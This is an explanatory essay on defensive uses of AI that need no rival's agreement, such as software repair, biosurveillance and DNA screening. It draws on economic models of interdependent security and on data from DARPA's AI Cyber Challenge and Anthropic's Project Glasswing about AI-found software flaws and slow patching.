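# Defensive uses of AI that need no rival's agreement

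## What is a unilateral defense, and what problem does it avoid?

Artificial intelligence can help attackers break into computers and design dangerous viruses, and it can help defenders guard against both. Some protective uses of AI require rivals to cooperate. For example, an AI system that checks whether two countries are keeping an arms treaty is useless until both countries give it access. Other uses work without a rival's agreement. An AI system that finds and repairs flaws in a hospital's software makes the hospital harder to attack as soon as the repairs are in place, and no foreign government has to agree to it.

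The hospital's repair is a *unilateral defense*, a protective measure that works without a rival's consent, participation or honesty. The *counterparty* is the rival state, company or other actor whose agreement a joint measure would need. The defender's suppliers and the programmers who maintain its software are not counterparties. The hospital may depend on these people and find them slow, but they are not trying to gain an advantage over it. The treaty inspector depends on *mutual adoption*, which means that it helps only once two or more rivals have agreed to use it.

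Four uses of AI are the main candidates for unilateral defense. In software repair, AI tools search code for flaws and write fixes. Infrastructure hardening makes power grids, water systems and other essential services harder to disrupt. Biosurveillance looks for new pathogens, for instance in a country's own wastewater, early enough to contain them. DNA synthesis screening checks orders for synthetic DNA to stop people who might do harm from getting the material to make a dangerous virus.

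### What agreement between rivals requires

Rivals can share an interest in limiting a danger and still fail to limit it, because neither can tell whether the other is keeping its word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this difficulty for states that might want common rules on advanced AI. A state that holds back alone may fall behind, and with some dangers it also gains very little safety. If a carelessly built AI system would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction, one country's care does not help much while another country builds such a system.

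States want to check on one another, which takes technology as well as goodwill. Baker and colleagues outline six layers of checks, ranging from security features inside AI chips to interviews with staff. Many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have never been seriously tested. Until research advances, a determined state could probably evade the layers that rely on chips and attached devices.

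Diplomacy is no further along. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The same month, Shih, Song and colleagues were still exploring what verification between the two countries could and could not do (2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). A unilateral defense does not depend on progress in diplomacy or verification.

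### Consent, participation and honesty

A measure can avoid one of these requirements and still depend on another, so each is worth testing for separately.

Consent is the rival's permission to begin. On-site inspections need it because nations must first agree to let inspectors in, so *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) classes them as dependent on access.

A defense requires participation if the rival has to do something itself. A government doesn't need a rival's consent to pledge never to release a certain dangerous kind of AI. But if the danger crosses borders, the pledge removes little of it unless the rival holds back too. Some of the monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues propose require both consent and participation, since the two sides would have to vet the hardware together and then install it between their AI chips.

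The easiest requirement to overlook is the rival's honesty. A state can photograph a rival's data centers from orbit without its permission or help, but even this monitoring works better if the rival promises not to interfere. Arms-control lawyers call satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing "national technical means." These methods can detect large buildings and unusual energy use. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, though, they are weak against violations in software and against concerted concealment, so a rival that hides things well can defeat them. The parties to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty addressed part of this problem by promising not to interfere with each other's national technical means, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, borrows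 the clause.

The hospital's repaired software passes all three tests. Once the flaw is gone, it doesn't matter whether a rival lied about planning to exploit it. But how much protection the repair provides still depends partly on how attackers and other defenders behave.

The defenses covered here change only the defender's own systems or those of willing partners. A pre-emptive strike on a rival's laboratory also needs no consent from the rival, but it is excluded because it is coercion.

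### Why a few months can matter

Speed matters because the same advance in AI often serves both attack and defense. The *offense-defense balance* is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a defender's spending. If an attacker must spend $10 million to overcome $1 million of repairs, the balance favors defense; if $100,000 is enough, it favors offense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses the phrase for the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, warns that work on defensive AI can shift the balance toward offense. A tool that helps people find and repair flaws in software can also help attackers find flaws to exploit. In biosecurity, the report cites a study suggesting that offense already has the advantage and that AI may increase it.

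If both sides eventually get the same tool, a great deal depends on who gets to use it first. Companies can restrict access to a model that runs on their own servers, but not to an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that define how the model behaves, and releasing them lets others reuse, modify and adapt it, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the most advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. An ability that is at first available only in a restricted model may therefore reach attackers within a year.

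Suppose criminals will have a capable AI model for finding software flaws from the start of September, and a group of hospitals needs four months to repair its systems with a similar tool. If the hospitals get the tool at the start of April, they finish a month before the criminals begin. If they get it at the start of July, with everyone's skills and budgets unchanged, they finish two months after the criminals begin. During those two months, the criminals can search for flaws the hospitals haven't yet repaired.

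Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly holds that defenders will succeed only if they adopt AI at least as quickly as their adversaries do, as summarized in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). Automating AI research could shorten all these intervals. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) treats it as a key question whether such automation changes how far defenders can deploy protective applications before harmful uses spread. Faster progress overall does not determine the answer.

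### Speeding up the useful tools

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose a strategy based on the order in which AI applications arrive. They recommend speeding up the development of applications that reduce the gravest risks, and they sort the promising ones into three clusters. Epistemic applications, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, help people see problems coming. Coordination-enabling applications, such as automated negotiation and an AI arms inspector that both sides could trust not to leak their secrets, help groups reach and keep agreements. Risk-targeted applications each address one danger, and include tools for information security, pathogen monitoring and synthetic DNA screening.

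A group can speed up an AI application by fairly mundane means. It can curate training data for a neglected task, write tests that let developers measure progress on it, or build supporting software around existing models. It can also persuade people who control computing power to spend some of it on the application. Sometimes the only obstacle is a poor interface. Forethought expects that outside effort might speed up applications that already attract investors by just weeks or a few months, and neglected ones by many months or even years. Even a small gain is useful if it makes a remedy appear before the harmful capability it addresses instead of after.

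Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that such a gain would last. For example, companies might have built the tool anyway, or a new generation of models might make the work obsolete. But it argues that even a short-lived gain is worth having if it arrives at a crucial moment. That seems right, but it depends heavily on guessing correctly which moment will be crucial.

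Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that speeding up a useful application can often be done alone, whereas delaying a dangerous one may need consensus. Forethought describes technological progress as "more unilateralist than consensus-based". Only one group has to make a breakthrough for it to exist. For example, someone who wants a better pathogen detector can start building it, but someone who talks one investor out of a risky project may find that another has stepped in.

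Building a defense usually requires no agreement from rivals, whereas delaying a technology usually does, but there are exceptions. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the advanced machines that print computer chips, and in 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, cites this as a case in which a monopoly can hold back the spread of a technology, at least for a time, and China's consent was not needed. A defensive project is easier to start because it needs no permission, but people building weapons don't need permission either, so the defense may not be finished first.

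A tool that can be built without a rival's agreement may still need that agreement to be useful. One laboratory could write the software for an AI arms inspector without asking anybody, but the inspector would protect no one until two governments had admitted it. Software repair needs no such permission, but having the tool isn't enough to make a hospital safer. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) finds that old code and slow procedures limit what defensive AI can do for an organization. These obstacles are internal, so the defense is still unilateral. A country that rents its defensive AI from abroad also risks losing it. *Sovereign by necessity* points out that access to the most capable systems can be revoked, and a foreign company or government may hold the power to revoke it.

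### Differential development and d/acc

The idea of putting defenses first is older than today's AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that if a technology has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or giant factories, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned. A ban that is sometimes broken is good enough for some technologies, but with others, such as destructive machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. People may still be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive, and get the defense into place before many independent powers have the weapon. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines,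 antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons.

Bostrom did not offer this as a substitute for cooperation. He thought many of the gravest risks "simply cannot be substantially reduced" by measures inside one country, or even most countries. He wanted security policy to shift gradually from unilateral strength towards an international system that could prevent arms races.

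Nielsen criticizes both halves of the argument. He thinks Bostrom dismisses imperfect bans too quickly, since people benefit from locks even though a lock won't stop a determined burglar. His more serious objection is that well-informed people disagree about which technologies count as defensive. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, for example, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. The 2002 paper also recommended developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, early because it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology, but few people today would call that a defensive project. The label "defensive" evidently depends on which danger the person applying it has in mind, and it needs rechecking as circumstances change.

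Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes building technologies that shift the offense-defense balance toward defense, with the added condition that they not hand more power to central authorities (restated in *d/acc*, Buterin 2025). He coined the name *d/acc* in 2023, partly as a reply to "effective accelerationism", an online movement that treats faster technology as the overriding goal, according to Big Think. The d stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive.

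He argues that the balance between attack and defense has to shift because easy attack creates a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and staying at the top permanently. He considers central control a poor way to shift it because "the center is often itself the source of risk". As evidence, he writes that government-funded research may have been the origin of the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. The research origin is a possibility, not an established fact, but his argument depends only on central bodies being able to make large mistakes. A defense that assumes good people are in charge stops being safe when they are not. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) covers a related idea, "sanctuary technology", which he describes as systems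 that provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

Defensive acceleration and unilateral defense overlap but are not the same. A government could run every repair and every pathogen sensor from one ministry without a rival's agreement, but Buterin would still object to the concentration of power. The economist Glen Weyl doubts that the label "defensive" is specific enough. "Defensive of who, from what?" he asked Big Think, and according to the article, almost anyone can sell surveillance or censorship as defense. The objection Buterin found most compelling is that very capable AI may arrive before the defenses do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises doubts about whether defenses can be effective enough in every domain that matters.

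Buterin illustrates success with an imagined pandemic in 2042. One day after the genetic sequence of a new virus is identified, an update is available that lets pocket air testers detect it. Clean indoor air has already slowed transmission. About 60% of people follow simple advice, putting on a mask when the tester beeps and staying at home if they test positive, and that is enough to make the outbreak shrink. The plan works without orders or the agreement of any rival government, but it does need a majority of ordinary people to take part.

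## When does acting alone protect the one who acts?

If a hospital repairs its software but shares a network with a careless clinic, an intruder can still get in through the clinic. Economists have studied this kind of dependence for decades, mostly with examples like dykes, luggage and stolen cars. Their models help show when a defense is worth buying even if nobody else buys one.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

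In the early 1980s the economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted shared goods by how individual efforts combine into the total that everyone gets. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies this sorting to computer systems and illustrates it with city walls. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the labor that goes into it, the city's safety depends on the sum of the builders' efforts. If the wall varies in height and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, safety depends on the weakest effort. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best effort.

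Asteroid defense is a best-shot good, since one successful interception protects the whole planet. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) points out that a wealthy country might therefore pay for it alone, because it has the most to lose and can spend more than others.

With a sum or a best shot, one person's effort can replace another's. In Varian's model, the party with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work, and the others free ride. Free riding doesn't work with a weakest link, because anyone who leaves a stretch of wall low lets the enemy in on himself too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction in experiments and found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. But with a weakest link, the party who cares least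 or has the highest costs sets the level for everybody. Varian shows that when costs differ between people, adding more of them makes such a system less reliable.

Hirshleifer's example was a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each owner builds a dyke along his own shore and the sea comes in over the lowest one. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that an owner can build a dyke around all of his land, including the side that faces his neighbor. Suppose two people each own half of a square island. Each has a shoreline two side-lengths long, and a full enclosure takes three. An owner who encloses his half builds half as much again, but he stays dry whatever his neighbor does. The neighbor can then use the inner dyke for free and build only along his own shore. Together they build five side-lengths, where cooperation would have needed four.

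### A neighbor who can pass on the harm

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyzes how a careless neighbor changes the value of protection. Its main example is airline luggage. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags, but most airlines do not screen bags transferred from other carriers. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 traveled in a bag from Malta through Frankfurt to London, where it was loaded onto the plane. Nobody inspected the bag at Frankfurt or Heathrow.

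The model has two identical parties, here the hospital and the clinic. Each decides whether to buy protection at a cost of *c*. An unprotected party is harmed through its own gap with probability *p*, and it passes harm on to its neighbor with probability *q*. Protection closes the buyer's own gap completely but does not stop harm passed on by the neighbor. A party that is harmed loses *L*, whether the harm comes from one source or both.

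If the clinic has protected itself, the hospital pays *c* with protection and expects to lose *pL* without it, so protection is worth buying when *c* is less than *pL*.

If the clinic has not protected itself, the hospital's expected cost with protection is *c* + *qL*, because the clinic can still infect it. Without protection the figure is *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*. The factor (1 − *p*) appears because harm from the clinic adds nothing when the hospital's own gap has already caused the loss. Protection therefore pays when

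*c* + *qL* < *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*

Subtracting *qL* from both sides leaves *c* < *pL* − *pqL*, or *c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. The clinic's carelessness lowers the most it is worth spending by *pqL*, because the hospital loses that much of the benefit to harm that would have reached it anyway.

Suppose that *L* is 100, *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.3 and *c* is 16. Protection is worth up to 20 to the hospital if the clinic protects itself, but only 14 if it doesn't, and the price of 16 lies between the two. The hospital's expected costs are as follows, and the clinic's mirror them.

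| | Clinic protects itself | Clinic does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hospital protects itself** | 16 | 46 |
| **Hospital does not** | 20 | 44 |

If both parties have protection, either one would raise its own cost from 16 to 20 by dropping it. If neither has it, either one would raise its own cost from 44 to 46 by buying it alone. Both outcomes are stable because neither party gains by changing course alone (economists call this a Nash equilibrium), even though each party's cost is 28 lower when both have protection. Of the 46 that a lone buyer faces, 30 is *residual risk*, the expected loss that remains after a party has done all it can alone.

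The trap is easier to escape than it looks. A hospital that moves first loses only 2, and the clinic then has a reason to follow, since it is choosing between 16 and 20. This can't happen in the model because both parties decide at the same time without talking. In real life, the hospital could tell the clinic what it has done.

A different price can remove the dilemma or make it worse. If protection costs 10, the hospital should buy it whatever the clinic does, though it still carries the residual risk of 30 if the clinic doesn't. If protection costs 25, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither will buy protection even when the other has, so leading by example won't help, and both end up at 44 when they could have had 25.

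Additional unprotected neighbors reduce the value of protecting oneself most when the harm can copy itself. If *L* stays at 100 and *p* at 0.2, but *q* falls to 0.1, Kunreuther and Heal's formulas imply that an airline among nine others that don't screen should still pay up to about 18 for screening, because a bomb goes off only once, probably on another carrier's plane. A computer among nine unprotected machines is worth protecting only if protection costs less than 8, since any of the nine can infect it. With 49 unprotected neighbors, that limit drops to about 0.1.

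That result depends heavily on the assumption that protection does nothing about harm from neighbors. Kunreuther and Heal mention one airline, El Al, that did screen transferred bags. In *Interdependent Defense Games*, Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz extend the model to include the share of passed-on harm that gets through the defender's own security. Suppose the hospital stops treating the clinic's computers as trusted insiders, and its checks block half of the harm that comes from them. If protection still costs 16, the hospital's expected cost when it acts alone falls from 46 to 31, well below the 44 of doing nothing. Blocking even a tenth would make protection just barely worthwhile. Such checks usually cost extra, like the inner dyke on Brooks's island, but the hospital could spend up to 29 on protection that blocks half and be no worse off than if it did nothing.

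A perfectly effective vaccine protects a person even from infected neighbors, which reverses the incentive. Kunreuther and Heal observe that a person then has the most reason to get vaccinated when few others have, and no reason if everyone else has and the disease can't come from anywhere else. So some people get vaccinated and others don't, even if they are all alike.

A protected party can also pressure its neighbors. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines with screening could publicly refuse bags from airlines without it. In a sequel, also titled *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther describe the smallest coalition whose protection would tip everyone else into protecting themselves. Subsidies can have the same effect, and in the hospital example a subsidy of slightly more than 2 per party would be enough.

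### Hidden trackers and visible locks

In the model, the probability of an attack stays the same whatever the defenders do. Kunreuther and Heal acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong for terrorists, and their discussion of burglary shows why it matters. If a burglar picks one of ten identical houses at random, each has a 10% chance of being the target. If one owner installs a perfect alarm and puts up a sign, the burglar avoids that house, and the chance for each of the other nine rises to about 11%. The owner is safe, but the street has just as many burglaries as before. This is *displacement*, the shift of an attack from a defended target to an undefended one.

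If the owner hides the alarm and connects it to the police station, the burglar can't tell which house to avoid, so he may avoid the whole street. The neighbors then benefit from *spillover*, the protection that one party's defense gives to others who did not pay for it.

Evidence for both effects comes from Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. It can be switched on remotely after a theft so that the police can find the car. American thieves could not tell which cars had one. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack was available, while rates of other crimes barely changed. In central cities, Lojack prevented about one theft a year for every three trackers installed, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997).

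A hidden tracker makes its owner's car easier to recover but no less likely to be stolen. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas one more tracker brought society benefits worth fifteen times its cost, and that owners received less than a tenth of those benefits. An owner's return was therefore less than one and a half times the cost, and drivers with theft insurance had even less reason to buy.

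In Mexico the same device had a different effect. Ford installed Lojack in certain models in four states, and its dealers advertised it, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records to compare thefts before and after. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, or about 119 thefts a year. But thieves stole about 22 more cars a year of the same models in states without the program, which offset roughly a fifth of the reduction. He found no clear rise in thefts of other models, which is consistent with thieves wanting parts for a particular car. The estimate assumes that local trends would otherwise have continued as before, but the contrast with the United States is hard to explain without the publicity.

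Even in Mexico, most of the prevented thefts did not reappear elsewhere in the data. How much theft shifts to other targets seems to depend partly on how many of them still lack the defense. Engine immobilizers, which stop a car from starting without its key, became compulsory on new cars in Australia in July 2001. Kriven and Ziersch (2007), in *New Car Security and Shifting Vehicle Theft Patterns in Australia*, found that thefts of new cars fell while thieves shifted to older models without the device. The UK government's *Reducing criminal opportunity*, as summarized by Russell Webster, compared countries and also found that thieves mostly switched to older cars at first, but that theft dropped markedly once a majority of cars had immobilizers. According to the report, security devices have not worked everywhere and do not explain the whole rise and fall of car crime.

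The European Union made immobilizers compulsory on new cars from 1998. *The engine immobilizer* estimates that the device halved the risk of car theft in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008, after counting thefts that moved to unprotected cars.

### Attackers who choose their targets

Chan and colleagues replace the bad weather with an attacker who picks a target and wants to do as much damage as possible. They assume that he can attack at most one site at a time, that protection costs less than the expected loss at a site whose owner knows it is the target, and that he gains from attacking an unprotected site. Under these assumptions, an outcome is stable only if at least some of the players choose at random. If every site is protected, the attacker does not attack, so each owner could save money by dropping protection. But once an owner does so, the site becomes worth attacking and the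 owner wants the protection back.

These outcomes can involve little defense. Take two sites with the earlier values for *L*, *p* and *c*, where *p* is now the chance that an attack on an unprotected site succeeds. Protection that costs 16 is worth buying only if a site's chance of being attacked is at least 80%. If the attacker is equally likely to choose either site, each faces a 50% chance, so neither buys protection. Chan and colleagues also ran their model on a map of about 27,000 networks that make up the internet. In the version with fixed values, none of the networks invested in protection, and the attacker concentrated on poorly connected networks at the edge.

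The assumption of one attack at a time fits a bomber, but a criminal with automated tools can try thousands of networks in a day, so a hospital can't count on him being busy elsewhere. Such attacks may be closer to Kunreuther and Heal's bad weather. They should also cause less displacement, since someone who can attack every target doesn't need to choose among them.

Varian adds an adversary more simply, by making the outcome depend on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort costs the defender less, relative to what each side has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to deter attacks. If it costs the attacker less, the defender has to spend to the limit and still faces attacks. This comparison of relative costs is close to the offense-defense balance.

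All of these models also assume the parties know the odds. For a kind of attack nobody has seen yet, a hospital would have to guess *p* and *q*, and a wrong guess could easily put it on the wrong side of the line between 14 and 20.

### Four kinds of defense

A party deciding whether to act alone needs to know what a defense does for it if nobody else has one, and how the defense affects everyone else. Defenses fall into four kinds based on these two effects.

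| What the defense does | Owner's expected loss | Other people's expected loss | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protects its owner | Falls | Stays about the same | Backup copies of a hospital's records |
| Also protects others | Falls | Falls | A hidden car tracker |
| Pushes harm onto others | Falls | Rises | A burglar alarm with a sign |
| Works only at high coverage | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | A dyke along one stretch of shore |

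*Coverage* is the share of suppliers, platforms or sites that apply a given defense. Screening DNA orders may need high coverage to work, because a customer rejected by one supplier can try another.

Defenses can move from one row to another. When immobilizers were rare, they pushed thieves toward older cars, but they reduced theft overall once they were common. The shore dyke starts to protect its owner once he extends it around the rest of his land.

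A software repair can belong to several rows at once. It protects the hospital, and also the clinic from anything the hospital might have passed on. Whether it harms anyone depends on what the attacker wants. A gang looking for a ransom may move on to the next hospital that hasn't made the repair. A foreign intelligence service that wants one patient's records can't switch targets, so it will probably keep looking for another way in.

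## Can AI repair software as fast as it finds the flaws?

AI now finds flaws in software much faster than people repair them. By November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had collected 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Maintainers had fixed 629 of them, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). How far a hospital can rely on AI repair as a unilateral defense depends on which stage of the repair process delayed the rest.

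A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone do something the software's owner doesn't allow, such as read private records. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) defines a *zero-day* as a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about. A *patch* is a change to the code that removes the vulnerability.

Under *coordinated disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing the details. The usual limit is 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The delay gives users a chance to update before attackers can learn from the details. *Remediation* is the whole process from a confirmed flaw to a fix installed on the machines at risk.

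### The path of one flaw

Billions of devices encrypt their connections with wolfSSL, an open-source library. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, found a flaw in wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge certificates, the digital credentials that show who a website belongs to. An attacker could then have made a fake bank site that looked genuine to customers.

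Discovery needs the least cooperation. The model reads the code and suggests where it might fail, and with open-source software it can do this without anyone granting access. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines each distinct crash or suspected flaw as a *candidate*.

The next step is *triage*, which means checking whether a candidate flaw is real and how serious it is. The model assigns a severity rating, then a person reproduces the problem, rates it again and looks for an existing fix. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do most of this.

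After a flaw is found, somebody has to report it to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers. AI can draft the report, but the maintainers have to read it and decide whether they agree. AI can also propose a patch, but a maintainer has to judge whether it removes the flaw without breaking anything else.

Once the maintainers of a library accept a patch, they release a new version, as wolfSSL's maintainers have done. But devices that contain the old version still have to be updated, and AI has so far done the least to help with this stage. A company that makes medical equipment, for example, has to build the new version into its product, and then a hospital has to install the update, perhaps after testing it and finding a night when it can switch the equipment off.

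None of these people is a counterparty, but between them they can still take months.

### Repair without people

The best early evidence that machines could repair flaws as well as find them came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real open-source projects without human help. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, describes the August 2025 final as the largest evaluation of autonomous vulnerability analysis.

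The organizers planted 70 new flaws in 54 million lines of code. Together, the seven finalists' systems found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%), according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA has also published higher figures of 86% and 68%, which are consistent with dividing by 63 instead of 70. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* gives 63 as the number of challenges in the final. On either count, the systems had improved a great deal since the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37% and patched 25%. They patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, so repair nearly kept up with discovery in the contest.

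The systems did less well on flaws that nobody had planted. They found 18 of these and produced patches for 11, all in Java code. They produced none for the six flaws in C, a language much basic software still uses, though the maintainers found and fixed one of those themselves in the meantime.

The average patch took 45 minutes. The most quoted result is the cost of about $152 per task, but a task could be either a patch or a demonstration that a flaw exists, so $152 is not the price of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final round, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 distinct flaws they patched, both planted and real. This probably overstates the cost for a single user, since seven teams were working on the same code.

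A fix for a planted flaw also doesn't need a maintainer to accept it or users to install it. DARPA later offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonuses for using their systems on important open-source software, and it tracked how they dealt with the maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time the program ended in March 2026.

### Thousands of findings, hundreds of patches

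Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to get important software repaired before attackers had models as capable as Mythos Preview. About 50 partners used the model on their own software and found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Meanwhile, Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

By May 22 those open-source scans had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. The outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of these serious ones. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and agreed with the high or critical rating for 1,094. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

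The dashboard covers flaws of every severity, and it shows how the totals changed over the next five months.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Most of the candidates never reached a maintainer. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, a rate of 94.2%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that this rate covers only about 17% of the candidates. It may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic prioritizes the ones that look most serious.

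Maintainers had heard about 5,087 of the flaws. Anthropic reported 3,225 of these directly, without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything at once. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports.

### Failure or backlog?

In November, a much lower number than 629 got most of the attention. Only 217 entries were marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, called this a "staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

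The ledger's count of 217 patches is almost certainly too low. The dashboard's total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity compared an earlier 421 patches on the dashboard with 202 in the ledger, and suspected careless record-keeping. The ledger may also lag because it conceals a flaw's name and project until the disclosure period ends. In the two months after Garrity's comparison, the dashboard's total rose by 208 and the ledger's by 15.

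Dividing the fixes by 37,966 is also unfair to the maintainers, who can't repair a flaw that nobody has told them about. The share of reported flaws that have been fixed, 12%, is a better measure, and it is still low.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count in May. Many reports were still well within the 90-day limit. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches with Claude and probably misses some. The maintainers also had too much to do, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

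The first reason has weakened since then, because the 90 days for everything reported by May 22 ran out in August. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 early reports and none for the roughly 3,500 later ones, about 60% of the early reports would still have had no known patch in November. Some of these may have been duplicates or fixed without an announcement, but it would take a great many such cases to explain so many missing patches, so overload looks like the main explanation.

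Anthropic's ledger marks 1,654 entries as duplicates, a label it uses when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug. It classes a finding that repeats an already known issue as withdrawn. Garrity also misreads the duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic held back its reports. In September he did count 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The internal duplicates still caused a problem, because Anthropic had already sent many of them out and some maintainers spent time on the same bug twice.

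Garrity also argues that the threat was overblown. VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of this year's total, and knows of attackers using only two of them. He could be right that the program is mostly hype, but attacks would also be rare if it were working and maintainers were patching flaws before attackers found them. The public catalog also leaves out much of the work. KIberblick notes that when a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the flaw doesn't appear in Anthropic's figures.

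### The people who read the reports

Garrity's description of the burden on maintainers is better supported. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In May he spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview and ended up with one low-severity vulnerability. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Poireault in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were awaiting a verdict. Since October 26 curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

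Other maintainers have been happier. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports another encryption library, said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better (Pogorelec, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026). He particularly valued reports with a working demonstration because an engineer can check them immediately.

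Part of the disagreement is about what makes a flaw serious. Of the flaws that both had rated by September, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, and the maintainers put 51.3% there. The outside firms agree with Claude much more often, giving the same rating in 88% of cases. A maintainer has information that the firm and the model may lack, for instance that nobody can reach the faulty code in normal use, or that the project never promised to withstand that kind of misuse. Even an accurate report of a real bug can therefore waste the maintainer's time.

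Anthropic responded to its own bottleneck by letting maintainers choose to receive findings without the outside check. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner in October. The service regularly scans a project and sends the results directly to its maintainers, with a suggested patch when available. These unchecked findings have no compulsory 90-day deadline, which takes some pressure off maintainers. Professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version, covering 48 projects. They accepted 85 as meeting Anthropic's standard for disclosure, classed 11 as genuine but already known or repeated, and judged one to be wrong.

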